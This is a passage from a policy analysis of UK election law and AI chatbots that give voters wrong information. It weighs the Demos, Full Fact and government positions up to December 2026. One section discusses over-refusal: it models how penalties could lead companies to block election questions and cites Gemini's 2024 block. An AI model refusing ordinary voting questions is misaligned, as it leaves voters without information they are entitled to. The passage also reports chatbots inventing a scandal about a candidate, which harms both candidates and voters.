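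It is less clear whether regulations could cover an invented scandal. Regulations can create duties about all kinds of illegal AI-generated content, even where the equivalent duty on social media companies covers only priority offences. They can also rewrite the parts of the Online Safety Act that deal with bots. A minister could try to use these powers to cover false statements about candidates without first making them a priority offence. But content is illegal only if it amounts to an offence, so the purpose that section 106 requires would still be an obstacle.

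The House of Lords had wanted to go further, and voted on 18 March for an amendment that would attach criminal sanctions to unsafe chatbots. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act includes such an offence. Wiggin says it created an offence of supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still described the offence as a proposal in June, six weeks after the Act became law. Stephenson Harwood's account of the Act fits RPC's version better, since it includes an offence of supplying tools that make fake nude images but no general chatbot offence. On either account, the measure was aimed at illegal or dangerous material and would not have covered a chatbot that got the voter ID rule wrong.

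### What Demos asked for

Demos has three main proposals. AI companies should be liable under defamation and electoral law for what their chatbots produce. They should have to build in safeguards for accuracy, and they should give researchers access to the information needed to check their services.

Liability would help candidates most. It could let someone like the victim of Replika's invented scandal sue the company, and a company that expected to be sued would have a reason to prevent such fabrications. But to bring hallucinations under section 106, Parliament would have to remove or weaken the requirement of a purpose, and making honest mistakes a crime would be a large change. Liability would also not address the wrong date unless Parliament created a new duty to voters, because that error injures no candidate.

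Of the proposals, accuracy safeguards best fit the errors about voting. Moores described them to MPs on 19 May, the day before Rangarajan's reply, after Lewis Cocking, a Conservative member of the committee, complained that none of the witnesses' solutions was radical enough. Moores said that during election periods AI companies should have to ensure accuracy, limit bias and publish more about how their services work, and that they should be punished if their chatbots spread misinformation. Demos's polling during the local and devolved elections found that over half of the public wanted more regulation in election periods.

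Public support for "more regulation" shows that voters dislike the current situation, but it doesn't show which rule they would accept. The phrase could mean a legal duty to give the right polling date or a ban on AI answers about candidates, and people who want one may oppose the other.

Access for researchers is the least controversial proposal and would make the other two easier to implement. Researchers could use records of voters' questions and the chatbots' answers to measure the error rate in real use. The Demos figure of 34.1% of all responses from the five services combined does not measure this. Companies would need to remove personal details first, because people's questions about politics can reveal how they vote. Hanno Fenech of the Center for Countering Digital Hate told the committee that a law passed in 2025 already allowed the government to give researchers access to platforms'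 data, but that this had been "long promised and long delayed".

Moores thought the UK needed AI legislation, but expected changes to existing law to achieve more in the next year or two. Demos's amendments to the Representation of the People Bill were therefore modest. One, which the MP Emily Darlington proposed, would have created a public library of paid political adverts. Another would have clarified how current law applies to deepfakes, but neither would have corrected chatbots' errors.

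Full Fact wants the largest online companies to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, as very large platforms and search engines already must in the EU. A company under such a duty would have to test how its chatbot answers questions about an approaching election and act on the results. Phoebe Arnold, who leads Full Fact's policy work, also suggested to the committee that people should be able to turn off AI in Google's search results, where Full Fact had seen false claims it had already fact-checked.

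### The government's position

Ministers have accepted that misinformation is a threat, but not most of the remedies. The government's July 2025 strategy on elections described democracy as "being threatened by misinformation", and days later the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, told MPs that he was very worried about future elections. But the Representation of the People Bill omitted two of the strategy's measures, according to Full Fact. One was a code of conduct to discourage campaigners from misleading the public, and the other would have required more campaign material to name the party behind it.

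The government has acted on chatbots mainly to protect children and stop illegal content. In a statement that Stephenson Harwood quotes, it promised to "tighten the rules on AI chatbots" and presented this as something families needed. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which also became law in April, lets ministers restrict children's access to online services. Arnold noted in May that the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, included no AI legislation. She thought the government's hopes for economic growth from AI put it in a tricky position.

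Moores declined to speculate about the government's motives but offered a more sympathetic explanation. She said the UK had spent seven years arguing over how to protect children online and had little room to deal with elections until that work was finished. She feared that Parliament would wait for a scandal that changed a result and then legislate in a hurry. Andrew Cooper, a Labour MP, objected that a steady drip of misinformation was already affecting results. The evidence for that is thin, and Stockwell had warned the same committee earlier that morning that a widely viewed deepfake does not necessarily change votes.

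### The case against a duty of accuracy

The Online Information Advisory Committee argues for restraint. It accepts that misinformation does real damage but argues that there may be "even greater threats from overreacting". It says that eliminating falsehood would take measures no open society could survive, and that people have a right to make up their own minds. The committee compares asking what Ofcom is doing about online misinformation to asking what it is doing about people being wrong on the internet.

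That comparison works less well for chatbots than for social media. A rule against posting a wrong polling date restricts a person's speech, but a wrong date from ChatGPT is a fault in a company's product, and requiring products to work properly is a more familiar kind of regulation. The committee's argument still has some force, because in UK law freedom of expression includes the freedom to receive ideas. A rule that made chatbots silent on politics would limit that freedom for their users.

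Moores warned that action against AI-generated misinformation carries "huge risks to free speech", so the disagreement is mostly about how far such action should go. Polling day, the voting age and the ID rule are fixed by law, and stopping chatbots from misstating them would not limit anyone's political freedom. But if Ofcom had to judge whether a chatbot had fairly described a candidate's record on housing, a regulator would be ruling on political argument in the middle of a campaign.

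Even simple questions would need an agreed source. Before the Scottish election, a warning on the Scottish Government's information site gave a registration deadline seven hours earlier than the Electoral Commission's. A company that relied on that page would have given a wrong answer in good faith, and under a fair law it should not be fined. A legal duty limited to voting procedure, with the Commission's published guidance as the standard, would avoid most arguments about accuracy and still cover the errors most likely to make people lose their vote.

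Refusals are the other main risk. Suppose a company gains *v* from answering an election question, the answer is wrong with probability *e*, and each wrong answer costs the company *f* in expected penalties. Answering makes financial sense only if:

*v* > *e* × *f*

To use invented numbers, if an answer is worth a tenth of a penny to a company and 5% of answers are wrong, refusing is cheaper than answering once the expected penalty exceeds two pence per error. A single reply from a free service cannot be worth much in practice either, and Google blocked election questions in Gemini in 2024 even though no law required it.

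Legislators could reduce this risk by regulating a company's preparations instead of punishing each wrong answer. They could require a company to test its chatbot before an election, have it search current official pages when users ask about voting, and correct errors the Commission reports. Fenech recalled that arguments over the Online Safety Act involved a similar distinction between requiring companies to have a system for dealing with a risk and telling them what content to allow. Such a duty would leave some errors unpunished, but a company would gain less by refusing every question.

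### The position in December 2026

The Representation of the People Bill has moved only slightly towards what campaigners wanted. It reached the House of Lords during 2026, but no amendment on chatbots' election answers is known to have passed. An amendment proposing a code of practice for platforms during elections had already failed. Arnold cited this as an example of government inaction, although the Public Bill Office, which is made up of parliamentary officials, rejected the amendment. In October, Rangarajan was still complaining that he had to apply laws from 1983 and 2000 to the 2026 campaigns.

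The Crime and Policing Act sets a firmer deadline, requiring the Secretary of State to report to Parliament by 31 December on progress towards regulations under section 216A, unless the government has laid draft regulations by then. The report or the draft regulations would show how the government plans to treat AI services that produce illegal content.

Ofcom has no new duty to check what chatbots tell voters. In its October report, Ofcom's advisory committee stressed that the regulator's role on misinformation is narrow and recommended keeping any response proportionate. Rangarajan asked in May for clear duties that Ofcom could enforce, but these would require legislation that ministers have not proposed. Under current law, if a chatbot gave Scottish voters the wrong date for the May 2027 council elections, neither Ofcom nor the Electoral Commission could penalise the company.
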